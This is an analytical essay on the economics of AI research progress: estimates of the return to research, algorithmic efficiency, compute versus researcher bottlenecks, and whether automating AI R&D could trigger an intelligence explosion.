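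Researchers who rely on similar AI models may also approach a subject in similar ways. Song and colleagues (2025), cited by Castellacci and colleagues, tested models from four companies on chemistry and physics and found that the models tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations above 0.8. Ten teams that take advice from such models may all choose the same unsuccessful approach.

Peer review could help unfamiliar ideas stand out, but reviewers seem to have become less sure of their judgements. Lu and colleagues found that reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. The decline is hard to interpret because the data include most of the conferences only from 2023. Some conferences now require authors to review papers, which Li and colleagues consider a sensible use of the growing number of authors. Lu and colleagues warn that prolific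 authors could then steer the field towards their own tastes. They support this with a simulation, but it assumes that reviewers care much more about their own tastes than about quality.

### When concentration is efficient

Concentrating on one approach may be sensible while it is working, because researchers can make useful progress by refining it and they benefit from shared tools and methods. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a field can exploit its current approach and still preserve enough variety for the next one.

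The history of AI supports both views. For decades before AlexNet, few researchers worked on neural networks and much of the field dismissed them, so that breakthrough depended on people who ignored the consensus. But concentration on neural networks then helped produce the next two breakthroughs. The Transformer came from researchers who already worked on neural networks, and today's large language models are built on it.

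The more crowded the main approach is, the less it slows when some researchers leave to try alternatives. Suppose 100 teams are refining it and ten leave. Progress on the main approach slows by 10% if λ is 1, but by only 5% if λ is 0.5. Heavy crowding is therefore a reason to spread researchers more widely, even while the main approach is still working.

A growing field can also become more concentrated while work on alternatives continues. Li and colleagues found that formal computer science publications grew by about 5% a year over the 2010s and early 2020s. If that rate held from 2017 to 2025, the number of papers outside AI rose by roughly a tenth while their share fell from 60% to 45%. The number of people seriously pursuing other approaches probably matters more for the next breakthrough than their share of the field. A small group of researchers kept working on neural networks for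 decades, but testing a rival to today's models may take far more computing power than a small group can afford.

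## Estimates of the return to research in AI development

Algorithmic efficiency measures improvement in AI methods more directly than paper counts, which are a poor guide to it. It rises as models of a given ability take less computing power to train. Comparing its growth with the growth of research effort gives an estimate of r, the return to research. A rough calculation from 2026 puts r near 1, but using other defensible figures gives values from about 0.4 to more than 2.

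### Dividing one growth rate by another

When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Taking logarithms of the idea production function and differentiating shows when this ratio is misleading:

proportional change in the growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of effort − β × growth rate of A

The ratio equals r only if the left-hand side is zero. It overstates r when progress is slowing, because effort is then growing too slowly to sustain its pace, and understates r when progress is speeding up.

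Cunningham and colleagues apply this method to AI. They take their efficiency figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates from published models that efficiency roughly tripled each year. For effort, they average the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending. They use these weights because a company that spends its budget well gets the same progress from an extra dollar on any input. An input that takes half the budget therefore accounts for half of the progress gained when all inputs grow by the same percentage.

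The companies do not publish these shares, but the main inputs have grown at similar rates. Total staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that effort triples each year. The growth rate of a quantity that multiplies by a fixed factor every year is the natural logarithm of that factor, so r is ln(3)/ln(3), or 1. If effort had only doubled each year, r would be 1.6, and if it had grown 3.3-fold, r would be 0.9.

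The choice of efficiency estimate matters more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that efficiency grew only 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, even for models that used the amount of computing power typical of notable models at the time. Other estimates cover every method that goes into a model, including those that developers apply after the first stage of training.

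| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| First stage, models that grow with the field | 2.1-fold | 1.07 | 0.68 |
| First stage, figure used by Cunningham and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| All methods, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.81 | 1.14 |
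| All methods, higher estimate | 10-fold | 3.32 | 2.10 |

With the lowest or highest value in the last column, permanently doubling research effort would eventually make training 1.3 or 4.3 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

The high figure is plausible because much progress happens after the first stage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that later improvements, such as better prompting and tool use, add a further threefold gain each year. Combined with a tripling in the first stage, this gives ninefold annual growth, and an r of 2 if effort also triples each year.

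Cunningham and colleagues compare progress in the first stage of training with effort on all stages. This gives the right answer only if effort on the first stage has grown as fast as total effort. If companies have moved researchers to later stages, the return in the first stage is higher than 1. Better training data may account for much of the progress, but there are hardly any figures for what companies pay for it. If that spending has grown faster than the rest of the research budget, true effort has grown more than threefold and r is lower.

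The figures also cover different periods, since the efficiency figure comes from a study published in 2024 and the staff figures run to 2025. Effort may have accelerated since then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI systems that write code had grown 100-fold in six months. When an input changes that quickly, progress is unlikely to be steady, and a ratio of growth rates becomes a poor estimate of r.

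### Earlier estimates from other software

Erdil and colleagues had estimated r for several kinds of software before anyone applied the method to language models in this way. For every field except chess, they had only an average rate of progress. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject.

| Field and period | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
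|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and efficiency here means needing fewer trials. SAT solvers look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, and linear programming finds the best way to allocate limited resources.

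A field can improve quickly and still have a low return to research if its number of researchers also grows quickly. Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solvers, but its r is lower because its number of authors grew by about 90% a year, compared with about 9% for SAT solvers.

The intervals are wide because each estimate combines a single observed growth rate with loose prior assumptions. Some of the observed rates are also rough. Erdil and colleagues based the doubling time for SAT solvers on a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and they assumed that hardware efficiency doubled every two years.

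Much better data exist for the chess program Stockfish. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers, and Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day as their measure of effort. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio gives an r of 2.4. A statistical model fitted to the detailed record gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, growth in testing could have sustained efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. The simple ratio overstates r when, as here, efficiency grows faster than growth in effort can sustain. It could also overstate r for AI, where nobody has a comparably detailed record.

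Chess is also one of the few cases in which the crowding exponent λ and the difficulty exponent β can be estimated separately. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, their logarithms rise in proportion, so only r can be estimated. The problem is severe even when growth is not perfectly steady. In the US economic data that Bloom and colleagues used, the correlation between effort and productivity is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of these data are therefore about as informative for separating the exponents as three independent observations. They could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

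Stockfish's testing effort rose and fell enough to break this link. The estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. Ten times as many tests would therefore have made the program improve about 2.5 times as fast. However, volunteers might run more tests when the program is already improving quickly, which would make testing look more productive than it is.

The two exponents are still unknown for AI, so an r near 1 is not enough to determine how much a sudden doubling of research effort would speed up progress.

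Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reviewed efficiency gains in several parts of AI and computer science. For example, the computing power needed to run an image recognition system of a given accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that AI software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1.

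These estimates measure effort by the number of human researchers, which leaves out experimental compute. If efficiency triples each year while staff doubles, counting only people gives an r of 1.6. If computing power grows 3.3-fold each year and is given equal weight, r falls to 1.2. Epoch AI also notes that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore depend on faster chips.

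### Gains that depend on scale

Computing power can also affect measured efficiency more directly, because some methods save a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues studied this by trying to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for roughly a decade of language models.

One study removed modern components from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The researchers also compared their modern model with an LSTM, a type of neural network that was common in language processing before the Transformer. Together, all the tested changes made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so measuring the improvements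 one by one overstated their combined effect. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain was only 76-fold.

Most of the missing gains appeared in experiments that trained models of different sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. A tenfold increase in computing power removed about 19% of the Transformer's avoidable error but only 14% of the LSTM's, so the gap widens as training runs grow.

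Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these trends to the scale of notable models in 2023. They arrived at a total gain of about 3,360-fold, made up of three factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes in the calculation | 2.6 | 12% |

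The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The Transformer is clearly a conceptual advance, whereas the new balance between model size and data corrected an earlier rule for scaling up the same method. If the extrapolation is right, one conceptual advance accounts for most of the efficiency gained in the first stage of training over the period.

Ho and colleagues had reached a very different result, estimating that the Transformer made training 7.2 times as efficient, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 46. That was about 20% of all progress on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years' worth. They also saw no clear slowdown after the Transformer's introduction in 2017, which seems to suggest a steady supply of further ideas. Gundlach and colleagues offer another explanation, that the Transformer's advantage over older methods kept growing because developers kept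 making their training runs larger, even in years when nobody found anything comparable.

Their estimate is also uncertain because they trained models of at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and extrapolated to training runs that used tens of thousands of times as much computing power. The total gain of 3,360-fold falls to 485-fold if the difference between the two trends is 25% smaller, and rises to 35,860-fold if it is 25% larger. The Transformer and the new balance between size and data account for most of the gain in either case. The study also stops at 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent progress from reinforcement learning.

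The measured rate of progress also depends on the method used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same improved type of Transformer every year, with steadily more computing power and no new ideas. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so growth against that baseline is zero. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures whether researchers are still finding better methods.

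Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the same study to show how much this matters. Efficiency doubled about every seven months when measured along the actual path of computing power from 2017 to 2025, but about every 13 months when measured at a fixed and fairly small scale. If effort tripled each year, these rates imply an r of about 1.1 and 0.6 respectively. Even the slower rate is mostly due to the Transformer.

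A low return at fixed scale does not prove that progress would be slow if computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have the computing power to use them. With a fixed amount, they might look for different methods and find some, as academic researchers already do to some extent. At the other extreme, better algorithms may be useful only up to a limit set by the available computing power, in which case researchers' good ideas would bring no benefit until more chips arrived. The historical record does not show which possibility is correct, because computing power has been growing throughout.

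Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that dependence on scale inflates estimates of r but argues that the effect is probably small. Davidson expects AI companies to compare their latest model with their own methods from a few months or a year earlier, when training runs were only slightly smaller, rather than with an LSTM.

Davidson illustrates the difference with a made-up example. A company trains a model in 2025 and a better one in 2026 with three times as much computing power. Its 2025 methods would have needed ten times the original computing power to match the new model, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and the amount of computing power it used in 2025. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 times as much to match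 that smaller model, the true efficiency gain is 2.5-fold.

Even this modest correction reduces r by about a quarter, from 1.10 to 0.83 if effort triples each year. Davidson's argument also applies mainly to the companies' private figures, such as the rumoured tenfold yearly gains. It gives less support to the published figure of threefold growth, which comes from comparing models over about a decade. Davidson calls on companies to publish the measurements that would settle the matter.

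Dependence on scale also makes good ideas harder to recognise. A method that would greatly improve a large training run may look unremarkable in a small one, or even worse than the existing method. Researchers who can run only small experiments may therefore discard it.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids some of these problems by holding the scale constant. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Because the hardware and the target stay the same, larger training runs cannot account for the gains. Between June 2024 and late 2025, the record fell from 45 minutes to less than three, a more than 15-fold improvement. Some of the methods behind these gains also work in larger models.

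The contest keeps a public history of who contributed what, which gives researchers a rough idea of how much work each improvement took. By April 2026 it credited AI agents with four recent contributions, according to the research organisation METR (2026).

A later study, METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026), used interviews with contributors to estimate that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If the cost per improvement did not rise, halving the training time would take about 70 such improvements and $175,000. A 1% gain saved 27 seconds when the record was 45 minutes, but saves less than two seconds now. Estimating β would also require knowing how much a 1% gain cost when the record was much slower.

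The study also compared people with AI agents. It defined the expenditure horizon as the budget at which both achieve the same speed-up. Agents are cheaper than people below that budget and more expensive above it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. This evidence is preliminary because the agents' curve comes from a single run. As The Decoder notes, METR also acknowledges that it tested agents working alone, whereas most researchers use AI as a tool. People who know when to hand work to an agent might do better than people or agents working separately.

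Cunningham and Manish Shetty describe this pattern with an "apple-picking model", in which an agent quickly picks the apples within its reach and then finds very little more. Suppose a training program has 100 possible improvements of 1% each, and an agent can find 15 of them. A budget large enough to find all 15 makes the program about 16% faster. A budget ten times larger gives no further speedup, even if it is spent on more copies of the agent.

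A constant λ does not describe this well, because the response to extra spending falls towards zero once the easy improvements are gone. More capable agents or a new method could make further improvements possible, but running more of the same search produces neither. The result may not apply to AI research as a whole, which offers many more problems to work on than one small training program.

### What the return means for investment

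Research effort in AI has been growing so fast that a one-time increase in investment makes less difference than it would in a stable field. If effort triples every year, it doubles every 0.63 years. A field that doubles its effort today and then keeps tripling it every year will reach each later level of effort 0.63 years earlier than it otherwise would have.

When research effort doubles, progress in AI takes a little longer to speed up, because the technology also reflects work done before the increase. The table shows how much sooner the field reaches a milestone, assuming progress was steady before effort doubled.

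| Original time until the milestone | Years saved if λ = 1 | Years saved if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 2 years | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 5 years | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 10 years | 0.63 | 0.63 |

In a field that triples every year, the time saved by doubling effort approaches 0.63 years for distant milestones, whatever the values of λ and β. Ten times the effort would save only about 2.1 years, because the field would have grown tenfold in that time anyway. With a constant workforce and a λ of 1, doubling effort would bring a milestone ten years away forward by five years.

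The same reasoning applies to a conceptual advance that arrives by chance. If the arrival rate rises with effort, doubling effort today makes the chance of an advance in any future month what it would otherwise have been 0.63 years (about seven and a half months) later.

Sustained growth in research effort matters much more than a single increase, but effort cannot keep tripling every year for long. Five more years at that rate would require 243 times today's effort. If growth in effort instead slows abruptly from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, and r is 1, growth in efficiency slows gradually.

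| Time since effort growth slowed | Yearly growth in efficiency if λ = 1 | Yearly growth in efficiency if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 1 year | 1.9-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 2 years | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 5 years | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 10 years | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold |

Efficiency growth eventually settles at 1.3-fold a year, the same rate as effort. After five years, training would be 12 times as efficient as at the start if λ is 1, or 24 times if λ is 0.5, compared with 243 times without the slowdown. The long-run growth rate depends on r. With an r of 2.1, the highest value in the earlier calculation for effort that triples each year, efficiency would grow about 1.7-fold a year. With the lowest, 0.37, it would grow only about 10% a year.

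These figures may be too optimistic, because a company that slows the growth of its research budget would probably also slow the growth of its training runs, on which some past efficiency gains depended.

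## How computing power and waiting time limit extra researchers

Estimates of the return to research mostly treat effort as a single quantity, but it combines people with computing power for experiments, and the two need not grow together. A company can hire researchers, or start more copies of an AI system, sooner than it can build a data centre. The output of these new researchers, human or AI, then depends on how well they can manage with the existing chips and how long each experiment takes.

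### Why ideas need experiments

Researchers cannot reliably predict from theory which changes will improve an AI model, so they train models and compare the results. They usually try an idea on small models, repeat the test at a larger scale if it works, and only then include it in the final training run, which produces the model the company releases. They also use computing power to generate training data and to train models the company never releases.

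Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 computing budget for research and development, which Epoch AI estimated at about $5 billion. The $5 billion figure is uncertain because it comes from press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter.

Two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed similar spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up 12.3% of this spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works, so final runs should take a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and the estimates have wide margins of error.

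The rest of the money pays for experiments and other work, such as generating data. Research also uses chips less efficiently than a final training run, since jobs fail and machines sit idle between tests. Research's share of the computation is therefore probably smaller than its share of the spending.

### What extra researchers can do with the same chips

Economists often describe how easily one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity function. Suppose research effort E depends equally on labour L and experimental compute K, and all three start at 1:

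E = [½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × K. At σ = 0.5 it simplifies to 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/K). Ten times the researchers with the same compute (L = 10, K = 1) then produce an effort of 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Adding more researchers shrinks the first term in the denominator towards zero but leaves the second at 0.5, so effort can never exceed 2.

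| Elasticity of substitution σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

Ten times as much of both inputs would raise effort tenfold in every row. Crowding reduces how much extra effort speeds up progress. With λ at 0.5, multiplying effort by 1.8 speeds up progress by only 35%.

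The equal weights are for illustration. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that leading AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and one-third on researchers. If σ is 1 and the weights match these shares, having ten times as many researchers raises effort only 2.2-fold.

The weights also affect long-run software efficiency. Ho and Whitfill's figures, derived from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, imply a return to research of about 0.95 when researchers and compute grow together. If only the number of researchers grows, the return is a third of that, or 0.32. Permanently doubling the number of researchers would then eventually make the software about 25% more efficient than it would otherwise have been, while doubling both inputs would make it 94% more efficient.

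### Two opposite answers from company data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. When wages rise relative to compute prices, a company that wants to keep costs down uses more compute per researcher. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company doubles its compute per researcher, σ is 1. If it uses four times as much compute per researcher, σ is 2.

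Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations of staff, pay, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they measured compute by the number of calculations, they estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, at 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other. When they measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

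A made-up example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, and the largest training runs grow 100-fold. A company keeps the same staff and runs as many full-size experiments as before. Measured in calculations, it now uses 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, which implies a σ of 2. Measured in full-size experiments, it uses the same amount of compute at ten times the price, which implies a σ of 0.

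The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of full-size experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and the second estimate depends entirely on changes in staff numbers. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

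The first estimate is less exposed to this problem, but it is unstable. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating compute prices. The drop below 1 matters because any value below 1 implies a ceiling on what extra researchers can achieve.

### Must experiments grow with the models?

The choice between the two measures depends on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do. Some methods help only at large scale, which suggests that experiments do have to grow. If researchers need tests at 1% of the size of the final run, testing gets more expensive with each new generation of models.

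Better algorithms would not solve this problem. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, a company can run twice as many experiments at the old level, but it can also train a more capable model with the same compute in its final run. Tests at 1% of the new model's scale would then use as much compute as before.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such large tests cannot be essential. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that scale. If progress had depended on those experiments, it should have slowed. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because some of the measured progress came from the growth of training runs itself, and a leading company's research compute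 may have kept up with its training runs even if the world's supply did not.

Researchers can also learn to predict the results of large runs from small ones. If a run with a thousandth of the computing power reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can test a thousand ideas with the computing power of one full-size run. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage like this does not change σ. The company can run more experiments at the start, but if σ is below 1, extra researchers can still speed up progress only up to a limit. To keep raising that limit, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments.

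### Measuring the trade-off directly

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly varied amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Random assignment would keep the most promising projects from getting both more people and more chips. The experiment would be expensive, but companies could reduce the cost by using AI agents in place of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

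Doubling one input reveals little about σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if it is 1, and 1.46-fold if it is 2. Few managers could tell these apart. A large cut would reveal more than a large expansion, and it would be cheaper. If a team kept all its researchers but only a tenth of its compute, its effort would fall to 18%, 32% or 43% of the original level for the same three values of σ.

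The length of the trial would matter too. A team that suddenly loses most of its chips may have little to do at first, then find projects that need fewer of them. Forethought notes that estimates from other industries tend to show that companies can substitute one input for another more easily over longer periods, perhaps because they eventually redesign their methods around whichever input is plentiful.

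Ho and Whitfill also propose assigning compute budgets at random and testing how well methods discovered in small training runs work in large ones. They caution that only organisations with enough compute to train a leading model could run the most relevant tests.

Existing surveys give less direct evidence. *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found that they were more concerned about talent and data than about access to compute. However, the survey team explained on AIhub that academics with little compute had already chosen projects that didn't need much. Their lack of concern therefore doesn't show that more compute wouldn't help them.

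*Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress?* reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. They considered what would happen if 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each employee, multiplying the available labour by 900. The interviews suggested that compute for experiments would probably limit progress, although the extra labour could get more out of that compute. These are informed guesses about a situation no one has experienced.

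### Work that cannot be done all at once

Even unlimited chips would leave some delays. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some calculations in training must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or better methods. Researchers also often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

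Suppose a project needs 12 rounds of experiments, and each round takes two weeks of planning and analysis followed by two weeks of training. The project takes 48 weeks. If ten times as many researchers can divide the planning and analysis perfectly, that part falls to a fifth of a week per round, and the project takes 26.4 weeks, which is 1.8 times as fast. No number of researchers could make it more than twice as fast. A σ of 0.5 gives the same figures because the mathematics is the same. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law.

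A laboratory could save some time by starting later experiments before earlier ones finish. If the first experiment has ten possible outcomes, a laboratory with plenty of chips could start the follow-ups to all ten straight away. This would save two weeks but waste nine of the ten follow-ups. Running three rounds at once would take a hundred times as many third-round experiments, so the computing power needed soon becomes very large.

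Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends this reasoning to research made up of many tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between the two to make progress as fast as possible. The parameter theta determines how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the others. In the main example, theta is −1, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5, and machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of spending.

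If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. Those tasks account for a third of what slows progress, so removing that third would make research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks, which would speed up research by another factor of 1.5. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, and the others needed equipment such as microscopes or particle accelerators, the limit would be a factor of 1.44.

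Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over tasks from people.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up with infinitely capable AI |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

The range of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more in this model than how well it does them. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, even if it did them instantly and at no cost.

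Jones bases the choice of theta partly on a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found a typical value of about −1 across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But that study examined how team members' abilities combine, and machines may not combine with people in the same way. Jones also gives the example of economics, where a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding has not improved at anything like that rate.

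The model could imply very fast progress in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking. AI research produces software, but its experiments make it more like a laboratory science. With two-thirds of spending on compute and theta at −1, AI that did all the human work perfectly and at no cost would speed up research at most 2.25-fold if the company spent its former payroll on more compute, and at most 1.5-fold if it could not get more chips.

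These limits assume today's research methods. If the extra researchers found ways to make experiments shorter or use less computing power, the compute-intensive tasks would speed up too.

### How much can a million agents do?

The possibility of running vast numbers of AI agents makes these limits more important. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that adding agents speeds up problem-solving but does much less to make harder problems solvable. In the experiments Naam reviews, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as more agents are added, and may even stop.

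Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so their number is a rough measure of how much work the models did. On average, each tenfold increase in tokens came with about 25% more experiments.

This comparison shows that AI activity can grow far faster than experimentation, but it is weak evidence about how useful the agents were. The agents may have used many of the tokens for other work, or to choose and analyse experiments more carefully. If OpenAI's chips were already busy, even excellent agents could not have increased the number of experiments much.

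In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimated that the feedback from AI to further AI research would need to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam calls for better data and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

Copies of one AI system also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make agents more varied than a human team.

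The main reply to Naam is that abundant labour can make limited compute go further. Forethought says researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early, and make every part of the software more efficient. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that they could switch to approaches that rely less on compute, or look for improvements that need no experiments.

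AI agents could also reuse old results more thoroughly than people do. Trammell notes that they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. An agent that has read the logs of every earlier experiment is less likely to repeat one, and might find an answer in data that a colleague collected for another purpose.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and a company has ten times its original number of researchers, so its effort is 1.8. If such savings also let it run five times as many useful experiments on the same chips, effort rises to 6.7. Without the savings, another tenfold increase in researchers would raise effort only to 2.0. But stopping bad experiments early gives a one-time gain, so these methods have to keep improving if progress is to keep accelerating.

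Forethought considers it implausible that unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers would speed up AI progress less than tenfold. It therefore suggests that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, compared with roughly 0.45 to 0.87 in estimates from other parts of the economy. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because σ is supposed to help predict the maximum speed-up. Forethought's objections to the economic estimates are stronger. Most of these estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital only roughly doubled, so they are a poor guide to a millionfold increase in researchers. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster.

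Recent mathematical results show that large numbers of agents can do more than routine work. In his introduction to Naam's essay, Noah Smith notes that many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics because agents can check their answers and combine ideas from many fields. The comparison is weakened by the difference in computing power needed, since checking a proof usually takes very little, while checking an idea about training may take a large training run.

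Trammell proposes a more direct test. Researchers could give the same problem, such as improving the NanoGPT training program, and a fixed amount of time to increasingly large groups of AI agents, and see at what size additional agents mostly repeat one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit rises. If it rises as fast as the number of agents, standard models of research remain a good guide. If it rises more slowly, AI agents could still speed up progress, but less than those models predict.

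### If growth in computing power slows

This matters more if companies cannot keep expanding their computing power. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how slower growth in computing power would affect AI capabilities. They used METR's time horizon, which measures how long people take to do the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

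In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency depends on experimental compute. Both kinds of compute have grown exponentially, and so has the time horizon. The researchers conclude that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would take about 14 months to double instead of seven.

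OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 show growth continuing at a similar rate until about 2028 and then slowing. One forecast estimates that if past growth in compute continued, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2029. With the projected slowdown, the date moves to 2033. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because AI would reach that milestone later and more of the progress towards it would happen after compute growth slows.

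Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the assumed link between training compute and capability but does not test whether researchers could make up for a shortage of experimental compute.

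The forecast's most important assumption is that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, so extra researchers, human or AI, contribute nothing. This assumption rules out self-sustaining acceleration. If labour can partly replace compute, a large increase in AI researchers would shorten the predicted delays. But if companies slowed their hiring along with their chip purchases, the forecast would change little.

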